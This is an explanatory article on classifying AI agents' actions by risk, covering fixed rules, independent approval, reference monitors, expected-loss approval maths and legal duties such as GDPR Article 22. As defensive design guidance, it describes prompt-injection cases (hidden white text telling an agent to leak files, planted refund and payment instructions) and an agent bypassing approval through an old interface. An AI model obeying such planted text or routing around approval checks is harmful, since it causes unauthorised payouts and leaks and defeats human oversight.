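# Which AI Decisions Need a Fixed Rule or Independent Approval

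## Model decisions, fixed rules and independent approval

Companies and public bodies now let AI models act as well as advise. Models pay refunds, grant access to files, change program code and answer the public. Their output is usually right, but nobody can predict which cases they will get wrong. An organisation therefore has to decide which actions a model may take alone, which ordinary software should settle by a fixed rule, and which need someone else's approval. Regulators are considering the same question. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of AI in retail finance in July 2026. Its central theme is the shift from assisting to acting, according to *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. The review describes a scale of human roles, from the "Operator", who uses AI as a tool on demand, to the "Observer", who watches results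 while the system acts within preset limits. Most retail finance firms are still near the Operator end.

### A refund in three stages

An online shop might use a model to answer its customers. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the £40 back. The model reads the message, looks up the order and sends the shop's software a request to refund £40 for order 812. Engineers call this kind of structured request a *tool call*. They use the word *agent* for a model that makes tool calls over several steps to pursue a goal someone has set.

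After a model proposes a £40 refund, something has to decide whether to allow it before payment software sends the money. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) call these three stages propose, decide and execute in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. In their scheme, the model picks an action from a finite list and fills in the details. A checker that contains no language model compares the proposal with the policy and with facts about the context, such as who the user is, and returns "allow" or "deny". Trusted software then turns an allowed proposal into the real command, which the model never issues itself.

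Their checker is one way to fill the middle stage. A shop could also let the model decide, and pay whenever the model classifies the complaint as credible. This is a *probabilistic decision*, which is right with some probability, and nobody can list in advance every case in which the model will approve payment.

The shop could instead put a *deterministic rule* into ordinary software: pay if the customer paid for this order, has had no earlier refund on it, received the order within the last 30 days and is asking for no more than £50. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone who can read the rule can test it before any customer uses it.

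A £400 claim might go to a supervisor for *independent approval*, meaning that someone or something other than the proposer consents to that one refund. The approver can be a person, a second model or a mechanical check, but it must judge on its own information, and the proposer must be unable to alter it. Asking the same model whether it is sure does not meet these conditions. Nor does asking a supervisor who sees only the agent's summary of the case, because a mistake in the summary will mislead the supervisor.

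Real systems mix these forms, so a decision that appears to follow a fixed rule may still depend on a model's judgment. For example, the rule "Pay if the photograph shows damage" still produces a probabilistic decision if a model judges the photograph. A rule gives its guarantee only when its inputs come from sources the model cannot influence, such as the order database for the amount and the courier's record for the date.

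### When the customer's message gives the orders

Suppose the kettle complaint ends with a line, written like an internal note, stating that this account qualifies for a full refund on every past order. This is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in material a model reads to make the model follow their instructions. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a researcher who asks an agent to summarise some papers. One of the papers contains an instruction, hidden from the researcher in white text on a white background, to read private files and send them out.

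The weakness arises because a language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's words and any documents the agent has fetched as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. The markers that show where each part came from are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them. Bhattarai and Vu derive a theorem from this: if a system tells commands from data by content alone, an attacker can write some text that has a non-zero probability of passing for a command.

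The proof is only a sketch, and "non-zero" could be very small. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training lowers the success rate of attacks. But a low rate gives less protection against an attacker than against accidents, because an attacker can choose the inputs and keep trying.

The wording of a complaint cannot influence a rule outside the model, because it does not affect whether £400 is more than £50. Bhattarai and Vu state that if the checker is correct and every action has to pass through it, no model output can cause an action that the policy denies. This guarantee covers only forbidden actions. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle and asks for £40 still gets the money, because the rule allows that amount.

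### Repeatable is not the same as predictable

Developers can try to make a model deterministic by setting its *temperature*, the amount of chance in its choice of words, to zero. The same message should then produce the same answer each time, which is useful for audits and for tracing faults. But the next customer will write a different message, and the shop will still have to guess how the model will answer it.

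*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, shows how much the two properties can differ. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the task and its difficulty. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question, without tools.

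The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. It had a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four tries at the same question, and a 97.5% chance of being right on all four. These figures are almost equal, so whether the model got a question right hardly varied from run to run, but it was still wrong on about one question in fifty.

A model's answers to related questions were also little help in predicting which one it would fail. Among the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the four-question families with any wrong answers, the model got only one question wrong and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. They got it wrong on 78 of 108 runs, while the other three questions together produced 11 wrong runs. A tester who had tried only those three would have passed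 most of the models.

The grading in the same study is a smaller example. Kelly and colleagues used a model set to temperature zero to mark the answers, and they describe this grader as deterministic. They then had a different model audit the failures, and it flagged about 3% of the wrong-answer runs as possibly correct or defensible. That figure is low and is itself a model's judgment, but it means some verdicts were still doubtful at temperature zero.

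A deterministic rule can still be wrong. If the programmer of the 30-day rule mistakes the dispatch date for the delivery date, every customer whose parcel spent a week in the post loses a week of the 30 days they are entitled to. Because the software repeats the mistake for each of them until someone notices, the rule can do more damage than an erratic model would. But a colleague can find the mistake by reading the condition, and a test with a parcel dispatched 33 days ago and delivered 28 days ago exposes it before launch.

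A fixed rule can govern a decision if someone can state the decision's condition and test it beforehand, as with "The customer has had no earlier refund on this order." Whether a complaint is sincere can't be tested this way, and writing it into software as a list of suspicious phrases would produce a bad rule. For such decisions, the options are to accept the model's judgement or to get approval from another person or system.

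### What a small error rate does at volume

An agent that is right 99% of the time sounds safe enough for refunds. If its errors are independent of one another, the chance that 200 refunds in a row are all correct is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

Even with an error rate of 0.1%, the agent would have the same 87% chance of making at least one error over 2,000 refunds. To keep the chance of any error in 200 refunds down to 1%, it would need an error rate of about one in 20,000. The shop would have to run some 60,000 realistic test cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, whereas it could test a £50 limit with a handful of cases on either side of £50.

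*Humanity's First Exam* measured this effect in its main result. On a single try, the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get all 16 answers right when it ran four times on each of the four questions in a family. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on the stricter measure.

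The simple formula assumes that errors are independent. For the five best models, which averaged about 97% on a single try, it predicts 16 correct answers out of 16 only about 60% of the time. The models did much better than that because their errors cluster. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Running the agent again and taking the majority answer could help with the second half at most.

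When errors cluster, the shop is more likely to see 200 correct refunds in a row than the formula suggests, but a 1% error rate still means two errors per 200 refunds on average. The shop may go a month without an error, and then the model may mishandle every claim that uses a new returns form.

None of these percentages carries over directly to a refund desk. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly during development, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. On families of text-only questions, which are closer to a refund desk's work, the nine best models still scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. A shop has to measure the error rate on its own cases. The results don't justify handing every decision back to people, either. Human raters working without aids answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly,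 even after the team had dropped every question that more than one of its four raters missed.

### Where the idea comes from

Long before computers, accountants developed a safeguard against unreliable decision-makers called *separation of duties*. Nobody may both start and authorise a sensitive transaction, so a theft needs two dishonest people and a mistake has to get past two people. The principle is still part of the internal control standard that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets for federal agencies. The current edition of *The Green Book* took effect with fiscal year 2026, and its full text, *Federal Internal Control Standards*, treats segregation of duties as part of designing any control. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* compares accountants' terms with engineers' and finds that they describe much the same ideas. It treats separation of duty as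 a form of authorisation in which two different people are trusted only when they act together.

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so it had to plan for malicious users who were authorised to log in. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. Anderson found that a commercial operating system of the time did not meet these requirements. It suspended its memory checks while its own supervisor program was running, and with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions,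 far too many to examine. Bhattarai and Vu base their checker directly on this model, with the AI agent in place of the untrusted program.

Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles for secure systems. One of them, *separation of privilege*, holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes. Once different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Prompt injection is a form of deception, in which an outsider tricks one of the key-holders.

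NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes an April 1987 paper in which David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied accounting controls to computing. They argued that research had served the military's need to keep data secret and neglected the commercial need to keep it correct. Their policy combined separation of duties with an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which let users change data only through procedures that keep the books consistent. An agent under such a policy can call the refund procedure but cannot edit an account balance directly.

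Later work made the same principle more flexible. A clerk may both prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but never issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. The rule applies to each transaction rather than to the job title, which suits agents well, since the same agent may propose one refund and check another that someone else proposed.

These principles have not been equally successful. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that separation of privilege had become standard security practice, while simplicity and *complete mediation*, which requires a check on every access, had not thrived. Without complete mediation, an AI agent may be able to bypass an approval requirement. For example, a shop might require two signatures on its refund screen but leave open an old software interface that gives the agent direct access to the payment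 system. The agent could then issue refunds without the second signature.

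## Sorting actions by what a mistake would cost

An organisation can't decide which of an agent's actions need a rule or an approver until it knows what the agent can do. It therefore starts by listing every tool call the system can make, including calls through old interfaces and shared passwords that nobody intends the agent to use. It then scores each call by how much harm a mistake would do and puts it in one of four classes.

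| Class | What happens | Examples at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Runs alone | The agent acts and the software keeps a log | Looking up a delivery date; drafting a reply for staff to send |
| Runs if a rule allows | Ordinary software checks a written condition first | A refund of up to £50 |
| Needs independent approval | Someone or something other than the agent consents to this one action | A £400 refund; new bank details for a supplier |
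| Not available to the model | The agent has no means of making the call | Deleting the order database; changing its own permissions |

### From a list to four classes

The list has to describe whole calls, meaning a tool plus the details the agent fills in, because one tool can belong in several classes. The refund tool, for example, appears in two rows of the table. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of small language-model agents, grades calls this way. Creating an email draft counts as a reversible, low-impact change, while sending an email to an outside recipient ranks one tier higher. An unfiltered bulk deletion can also rank above a filtered one.

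Some agents operate a web browser or a whole computer instead of a fixed set of tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that such an agent can take any action a person could take at the same screen. The list for these agents has to cover every account they can use and everything those accounts permit.

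New calls will also turn up after the list is finished, for instance when a supplier updates its software. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no approval policy covers it.

The shop should first withhold from the model any decision where the worst mistake is one the shop could neither repair nor survive, and no available approver would reliably catch it. For the remaining decisions, a written rule is the cheapest safeguard, provided someone can state the whole condition and draw its inputs from records the model can't alter. Where no such rule is possible, the shop should require approval if it is worth the cost, and otherwise let the model decide alone. Some laws require a person to make the decision regardless of cost.

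### What makes a mistake expensive

*Reversibility* matters more than any other criterion in classifying a decision, and it is harder to judge than it looks. An action is reversible if someone can undo all its effects, at a known cost, before they do harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must already be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. An email to a customer fails the last condition even if the shop deletes its own copy. Restoring a private file from a backup can also cause problems. In the paper's tests, doing so wiped out changes that someone else had made since the copy was saved.

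Raters often disagree about reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools and put 115 of them (21.5%) in the least reversible of five classes. When Sufi then reviewed a sample, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. The check was weak because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had suggested. But the reasons for the differences are useful, and included whether an outsider might see the change and who can reverse it.

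Whether an action can be undone can also depend more on the organisation than on the tool. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for agents' actions, classes adding text to a file as irreversible. But in a simulation, Waghmare and Sufi restored all 15 such additions that met their conditions for a private backup. Whoever scores a tool call should therefore record which backup or recall procedure the score relies on, and someone should test that procedure.

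The *size of the loss* is whatever can't be recovered. If the shop sends £60,000 to the wrong account and the bank recovers £45,000, the loss is £15,000 plus the staff time. *Reach* is the number of people, records or systems that one mistake affects, which engineers call the "blast radius". A wrong returns deadline misleads one customer if it appears in a reply, but every reader if it appears on the help page.

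It also matters *who bears the loss*. The shop may risk its own £40, but if the agent wrongly marks a customer as a fraudster, the customer suffers without having had a say. The damage also depends on *how long it takes someone to notice*. A customer will complain about a missing parcel within days, but a supplier whose bank details have changed may not complain until an invoice is overdue, and by then several payments may have gone to the wrong account.

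*Exposure to hostile input* raises the chance of a mistake. An agent that reads only the shop's stock table is harder to trick than one that reads customers' messages. The score can be finer than a yes or no for whether the agent reads outside text. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, when the invoice contains a line asking for payment to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice but must take the payee from the user.

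The last criterion is *whether someone can write the correct condition as a rule*, which is possible for the £50 limit but not for whether a reply is tactful. IMDA prefers fixed limits in software to instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. It accepts, however, that a model may be the better safeguard where the harm takes many forms, as with offensive content.

Before the automation company Dayos put an agent in charge of its internal IT tickets, it scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step, according to a case study published by IMDA. The agent now handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. Another 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining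 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

The company describes the first group as fully reversible and audits a sample every two weeks, but access requests probably aren't fully reversible. Someone who obtains access by deception can copy files the same afternoon, and revoking the access later doesn't undo the copying. The person who asks for a fix also confirms the agent's proposal, so the confirmation isn't independent approval.

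### When approval pays for itself

When a decision has no good rule, a short calculation shows whether an approver is worth having. Suppose a proposed action is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong action causes an unrecoverable loss *L*. If the action runs without approval, the expected loss is *pL*.

An approver costs *c* per review and stops a share *h* of the wrong actions, the *catch rate*. A loss of *p*(1 − *h*)*L* still gets through on average. The approver also stops a share *f* of the harmless actions, the *false alarm rate*, and each wrongly refused action costs *g*. The expected cost with approval is therefore

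c + p·(1 − h)·L + (1 − p)·f·g.

Approval pays when this comes to less than *pL*, which simplifies to

**p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·g.**

The loss the approver prevents is on the left, and the cost of preventing it is on the right. The figures below are invented, but a shop could replace them with its own. The £3 pays for about five minutes of a clerk's time, and the £25 covers a call to the supplier on a phone number already on file.

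| | £40 refund | Supplier's new bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong (p) | 2% | 1% |
| Catch rate (h) | 80% | 80% |
| Unrecoverable loss (L) | £40 | £60,000 |
| Cost of a review (c) | £3 | £25 |
| False alarm rate (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a wrongly refused action (g) | £10 | £200 |
| **Loss prevented (p·h·L)** | **£0.64** | **£480** |
| **Cost of approval (c + (1 − p)·f·g)** | **£3.49** | **£34.90** |

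Reviewing the refund costs more than five times what it saves. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 80p. With the other figures unchanged, human review becomes worth its cost at a refund of about £218, so the shop could reasonably set its limit there. An automatic rule costs almost nothing per check, so it can be worth using for much smaller refunds. A rule that stops half of the wrong £40 refunds and 1% of the right ones saves 40p per refund and loses about 10p by wrongly refusing customers.

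For the bank details, however, approval is worthwhile because it prevents losses of nearly 14 times its cost. That result depends on the catch rate, which can be far below 80% in practice. In a coding study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. A finance clerk who phones a supplier is doing a different task, but one who clicks "approve" without phoning might do no better than the testers.

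At a catch rate of 13.6%, approval of the bank details prevents £82 of expected loss for £35, so the test still favours it. It would do so down to a catch rate of about 6%. But £518 of the original £600 of expected loss now gets through, and the shop has a third option, which is to take the call away from the model. If that costs £200 for each legitimate change, the expected cost is £198. Approval costs £155 in total when the catch rate is 80%, and £553 when it is 13.6%. Below a catch rate of about 73%, the shop does better to keep the agent away from bank details altogether. (This assumes that staff who make the change by hand get it right. If they don't, the £200 has to include their mistakes.)

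The answer also depends on *p*. If only one change in 1,000 is wrong, the approver has to catch at least 58% of the wrong ones for the review to pay for itself. A more reliable agent therefore needs an approver with a higher catch rate to justify the same fee. IMDA warns that continuous approval leads to alert fatigue, so the catch rate may also fall as the number of requests grows. Sending every £40 refund to the clerk who checks bank details could make both checks worse.

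The same reasoning applies to software that can only allow or refuse an action. Refusing costs (1 − *p*)*g* on average, so it is better than running the action when *p* is above *g*/(*L* + *g*). This threshold is 20% for the refund and a third of one percent for the bank details. Yan and colleagues point out more generally that blocking is itself an action that can cause losses. Their controller scores a correct release and a correct refusal equally, which would put the threshold at 50%, and developers then adjust it using trial data. A single threshold for every tool would be far from the right one for most of them.

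Organisations with fewer reviewers than risky actions have to rank those actions for review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) ranks them by the chance of error, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, the impact and the cost. It includes the reviewer's ability because review adds nothing when the reviewer can't tell a good answer from a bad one. When reviewers could check a fifth of outputs, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix. The case for the fuller ranking is mainly the logic of the formula, which gives even a likely error low priority if a reviewer can do little about it.

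### Where expected loss misleads

A one-in-a-million chance of losing £50 million has an expected loss of £50, and so does a 1% chance of losing £5,000. The shop could take the second risk every week, but a £50 million loss would close it. Nobody can check the one-in-a-million figure either, because by the same arithmetic that called for 60,000 clean test cases to establish an error rate of one in 20,000, it would take three million. For actions that risk a loss this large, it makes more sense to limit the possible loss, *L*, than to argue about its probability, *p*. For instance, the agent could be given an account that never holds more than £5,000.

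*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows a method from insurers to limit total losses. Software prices each action against a safe default, such as drafting a large refund for a person to sign instead of paying it, and deducts the price from a fixed reserve. When the remaining reserve can't cover an action, the software downgrades it or passes it to a person. The limit that separates small payments from large ones stays the same however much reserve is left, so a large reserve doesn't make large refunds routine. In a live test of three models on a database, the scheme prevented all realised losses when the reserve was small. The reserve needed to release half of an agent's authority differed by a factor of 22 across four test environments, so one organisation's reserve is a poor guide to what another needs.

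The formula also counts only the losses that someone puts into it. If the agent wrongly marks a customer as a fraudster, the shop may lose one sale, while the customer loses an account and perhaps their credit elsewhere. If *L* included only the shop's loss, approval would never be worth its cost. *L* should therefore include the customer's loss, and where nobody can credibly put a price on that loss, the shop should decide how to handle that class of action without the formula. Chen does this by ranking any action that binds a third party above any payment, however large. The reasoning is that an insurer can price lost money, but the agent's operator cannot cancel someone else's obligation on its own, whatever its budget.

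Scoring calls one at a time can also miss harm that several calls cause together. Under the £50 rule, a dishonest customer with 100 accounts could collect £5,000 without any refund breaking the limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which instructions planted in a vendor's note divert an agent partway through a task. The agent then asks to email a file called report.csv to the company's auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the email completes a sequence that the company forbids. A daily cap on refunds deals with the first problem. The second needs a record of what went into the file, which the paper's design keeps without relying on the agent's own account.

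### How published schemes differ

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes "autonomous" actions on its own because they are low-risk and reversible. "Notify" actions carry more risk, so the agent takes them but an operator is told. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's approval first. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers.

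The notify tier has no counterpart among the four classes above. It lets an operator stop an action only if they read the notice before the action happens. An operator who learns tonight that the agent has scheduled a price change for tomorrow morning can cancel it, but a notice about an email already sent is only a record. AWS's tiers also leave out actions that an agent should never be allowed to take, although its gateway could block them.

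Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sorts agents instead of actions, and covers only prompt injection. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

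The shop's refund agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' messages, sees customer records and pays out money. Meta counts ordinary software guardrails among its preferred safeguards, so the £50 rule could serve as the validation for payments. It would not cover the agent's replies, which could reveal one customer's address to another. The shop could prevent this by letting the agent see only the records of the customer it is talking to.

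Singapore's framework is broader. IMDA published it in January 2026 and revised it in May, adding system complexity and the use of outside suppliers to its risk factors. It separates factors that make a mistake severe, such as access to sensitive data, from those that make one likely, such as a complex task or exposure to the open web. It suggests human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual (a delivery route twice the normal length, for example), and for any that the user has chosen to check.

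These schemes and the expected-loss test give different results for small irreversible actions. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, and AWS sends every irreversible action to a person. Read literally, both would have someone review a £40 refund, even though the review costs five times the loss it prevents. Elsewhere, IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a preset amount. That seems the better reading, because even when a mistake can't be reversed and costs the full *L*, *L* may be only £40.

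Meta, AWS and Dayos disagree about code changes. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can change production systems with little human involvement because filters keep untrusted material away from it. AWS would hold a high-risk change for approval regardless of what the agent had read, and Dayos keeps its agent out of production deployments entirely. They differ because they are guarding against different threats. Meta says its Rule of Two does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, and an agent that nobody has attacked can still delete the wrong table. An organisation can use both approaches by applying the Rule of Two to each agent and then sorting that agent's actions by how much harm a mistake could do.

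There is some evidence that an agent's earlier steps should affect how its next step is classified. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under several approval policies. One policy required approval when an agent that had already read data tried to contact an outside address not on an approved list. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular call. A simpler policy that separated reading from writing would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler policy would have required 1,895 approvals, and the stronger one only nine more. The stronger policy caught the other 11 attacks because it treated a visit to a web page as a way to leak data. A replay can't show how people would have answered the requests.

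The schemes also disagree about which actions belong at the top of the scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes of action, with reading records at the bottom. It places changes to access rights and infrastructure above moving funds, and creating or empowering other agents at the top. Chen's top class is actions that bind a third party. The financial scheme has a good reason to rank access changes above payments, since a single wrong permission can allow many wrong payments.

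### How often agents do things that cannot be undone

The burden of an approval policy depends on how many actions need approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers the largest count. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. It then had its own model, Claude, assess each call from the surrounding context, including scores from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy.

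By these estimates, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% involved a person in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. Being involved is also a much weaker condition than approving the action. Involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. However, Anthropic could not see checks that customers made after the output left its service, so some calls that looked unsupervised may have had a reviewer.

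The 0.8% figure should also be read with caution because almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and each edit counts as a call. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests. Risk also varied between kinds of work, which an overall average doesn't show. Groups of calls that retrieved patients' medical records had a mean risk score of 4.4, against 2.2 for autonomous cryptocurrency trading. These scores are only Claude's general impressions, but they are a reason not to let every read-only call run unsupervised.

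If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would have 80 to review. The replay by Waghmare and Sufi suggests a much heavier load for other kinds of work. Their stronger policy, which also covered partly reversible actions, produced 1,904 requests over 8,761 calls in harmless runs, or more than one call in five. A company can find its own figure by applying the proposed classes to a week of its agents' logs before it promises that a person will check.

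## Decisions where the law requires a person

For some decisions about people, the law requires a person to take part, whatever a reviewer costs and however accurate the model is. The expected-loss test assumes that an organisation is free to choose its safeguards, which isn't true for these decisions. Four laws impose this requirement in quite different ways.

| Law | What triggers the duty | When a person must act | Status in December 2026 |
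|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A fully automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone | Before the decision; if an exception applies, usually on request afterwards | In force since May 2018 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | The same kind of decision | Usually on request afterwards | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | An AI system for a use on the Act's "high-risk" list | While the system runs; two people confirm each remote biometric identification | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
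| SB 1120 (California) | A health insurer's software reviews whether care is medically necessary | Before the insurer denies, delays or changes care | In force since January 2025 |

A second model can approve other decisions, but it can't meet any of these duties. Replacing the model with a fixed rule doesn't always remove them. Article 22 covers every kind of automated processing, so it applies both to language models and to ordinary software that refuses loans to applicants below a set income. The AI Act is narrower and excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

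### When a score is already a decision

According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a 1978 French law barred courts from judging someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies a similar ban to companies and public bodies.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, set out the conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22 applies when an organisation has made a decision about someone, automated processing alone produced it, and the outcome changes the person's legal position or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example. Closing a trader's account for suspected fraud probably has a significant enough effect too, but a decision on a disputed £40 refund probably doesn't.

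An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

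The court disagreed and held that calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. On SCHUFA's reading, OQ could not have obtained an explanation, because the agency would not have owed her one and the bank generally would not have known how the score worked. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

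Under the ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how lenders behave (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). A company that sells scores or fraud flags therefore can't tell from its product alone whether the article applies to it. It has to find out how often its customers depart from the score, and the court didn't specify what percentage would be enough.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority applied the same prohibition to Uber and fined it €824.99 million. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or poor ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority's deputy chair said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed, according to the European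 Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law that would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to settle its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing text applies until the institutions agree.

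### What counts as a token review

A company can't avoid Article 22 just by putting a person at the end of an automated process. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities issued in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", as Rijo notes. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. Under Dutch guidance of July 2025, reviewers should weigh relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, so an officer needs to see more than a score.

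In an earlier case brought by drivers, Uber said that its risk team in Kraków investigated every fraud signal by hand. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown these checks to be much more than "a purely symbolic act" (WageIndicator, April 2023). The court also had no examples or figures showing what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and overturned the lower court on this point (Fountain Court, 2023).

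A company can look for the same warning sign in its own records. Suppose 2% of a model's refusals are wrong, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors checks 500 refusals. The reviewer should reverse about eight. If the errors are independent, the chance of no reversals is 0.984^500, or about one in 3,000. A log of 500 refusals without a reversal therefore suggests that the reviewer isn't checking them properly, or that the model is much better than the company thought. Frequent reversals don't prove that the review works, because the reviewer could be reversing the wrong cases.

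### Britain's move from before to after

The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit but has now replaced it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows organisations to fully automate most significant decisions. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework built on safeguards.

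Under the Act, a fully automated decision that uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal ground. The Act also rules out full automation where an organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis that includes preventing crime. A shop that uses this basis to close the accounts of suspected fraudsters therefore needs a person involved in the decision.

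Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling (automated evaluation of a person) produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on which cases count, and the data protection regulator opened a consultation on guidance in March 2026. The intelligence services have a weaker test, which requires only that a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An officer who could press "approve" but always presses "refuse" would meet this test but not the general one.

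### One refused loan under both laws

Suppose Ana applies online for a loan. A credit agency's model gives her a score of 412, and the bank's software, which refuses everyone below 450, turns her down within a minute. The agency has wrongly put a stranger's unpaid debt on her file.

If Ana lives in Lisbon, the refusal meets all three conditions of Article 22 and is unlawful unless an exception applies. The bank would probably argue that automation is necessary for entering into the contract, and would have to show why a less intrusive process wouldn't work. If it succeeds, Ana can still demand that a person look at her case and ask for an explanation. Rijo explains that a CJEU ruling of February 2025 entitles her to learn the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that pleads trade secrecy must take its claim to a regulator or court. If the bank follows the score in almost all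 cases, the agency also needs an exception.

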